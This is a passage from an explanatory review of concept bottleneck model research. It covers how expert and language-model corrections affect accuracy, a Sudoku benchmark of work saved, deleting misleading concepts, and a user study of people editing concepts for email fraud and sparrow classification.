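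The language model was less useful than the expert because it mostly made mistakes about whether the robot had knees. The bottleneck's own detector did no better than guessing on this concept, so the concept needed correction most often. When the team swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the sizes of their gains switched too. A corrector's accuracy on the concepts that the bottleneck gets wrong therefore matters more than its average accuracy.

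Constraining weights to look sensible can also reduce the benefit of correcting concepts. A designer might reasonably forbid a negative weight on knees, since both types of robot can have them. This constraint set the weight to zero and made the model more accurate before corrections, because it no longer used a concept it could not detect. But the true weight was negative, so correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model.

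Corrections lowered accuracy when the concepts were generated automatically. With concept labels from CLIP, an ordinary bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after perfect corrections. To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the models' concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to 0 or 1. This changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had relied on information leaked through the exact values of the concept predictions, and any correction erases that information. Corrections barely affected the accuracy of concept embedding models and did not improve it.

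The team's second benchmark measures how much routine work a model can take over. The task is to check whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, and the 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. The model has to be right on 99% of the boards it decides and may leave the rest to a person. The work saved is

share of boards decided − average share of concepts that a person checks.

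Suppose a model decides 84 of 100 boards, after a person has checked 3 of the 27 concepts on 20 of them. Those checks take 0.20 · 3/27 = 2.2% of the work of checking every concept on every board, so the model saves 84% − 2.2% = 81.8% of that work.

On clear images, the ordinary bottleneck saved 79.8% of the work without any checks and 81.9% with up to three checks per uncertain board. The black box saved only 2.6%, probably because it had to learn the whole rule from 1,000 boards without being given the rule's parts. Checking every uncertain concept let the bottleneck decide more boards but lowered the work saved to 74.5%. For the concept embedding model, the same checking raised the work saved from 72.5% to 86.1%, although the uncertainty is around ten points.

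On blurry images, each concept detector was only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. On these images, the ordinary bottleneck saved 58.8% without checks and 66.6% with up to three checks. Sudoku suits these models unusually well because the concepts are complete and determine the label exactly. Skirzyński and colleagues expect similar results in document checking, where many conditions must also hold at once, but caution that the benchmarks may overestimate performance on real data.

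### Deleting a concept from the whole model

A user may also want to remove a misleading concept for every input. In the MetaShift test described earlier, deleting "cat" cut a linear bottleneck's accuracy on beds from 78% to zero. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* concludes that the linear model had relied entirely on cats. This cannot be quite right, because the test photographs showed beds with dogs. Another possible cause is that CLIP's concept scores are rarely zero, so deleting a concept with a large weight lowers the score for "bed" on every image, even those without cats. Adjusting the model's constant term afterwards might have prevented some of the drop.

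Deleting clearly irrelevant concepts reduced accuracy less in the paper's own non-linear model than in the linear model. On CIFAR-10, the non-linear model's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 95.1%, while the linear model's fell from 96.4% to 85.1%. The comparison somewhat favors the non-linear model, because 5 concepts were deleted from it and 13 from the linear model.

Retraining a model after deleting concepts can recover the lost accuracy. On Waterbirds, deleting the background concepts reduced the linear model's accuracy from 67.8% to 50.0%, no better than guessing, and the non-linear model's from 70.4% to 61.4%. Retraining on the remaining bird concepts raised accuracy to 71.6% for the linear model and 72.7% for the non-linear model, higher than before the deletion. It is useful to be able to read and delete a bad concept, but the other weights may need to change as well.

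### Do people make the corrections?

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested concept models with 705 people. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". The other told two species of sparrow apart, using features such as a striped chest. Each person classified ten items, and the model's label was right for eight of them. Participants got either no support, the model's label alone, the label with a fixed list of six concepts, or the label with concepts they could edit.

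| People's accuracy (%) | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Sparrows | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

In both studies, people who had the concepts did significantly better than people without support, but not significantly better than people who had only the label. People with the concepts were also only two or three percentage points more accurate than the model alone. The fixed list did help when the model misjudged an email. In those cases, people who had the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who had only the label.

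About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly above the label-only group. This is weaker evidence than the full comparison, because people who choose to edit may be more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues argue that carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. They think editing helps most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see.

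People edited wrong concepts more often than right ones, but they still left most of the wrong ones unchanged. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, and for emails, 22% and 9%. They had only six concepts to check, and the researchers had chosen sparrow photographs in which every feature was visible. Some of the simulated experiments assume someone will correct as many as 143 concepts without a mistake.

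Editing may also have made people trust the model less. In both studies, participants who edited concepts were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice, although overall trust did not differ significantly. Some loss of trust could help people notice the model's errors, but it could also lead them to reject correct answers. That does not seem to have happened among the sparrow participants who edited concepts, since they were right on 91% of the birds the model had classified correctly.
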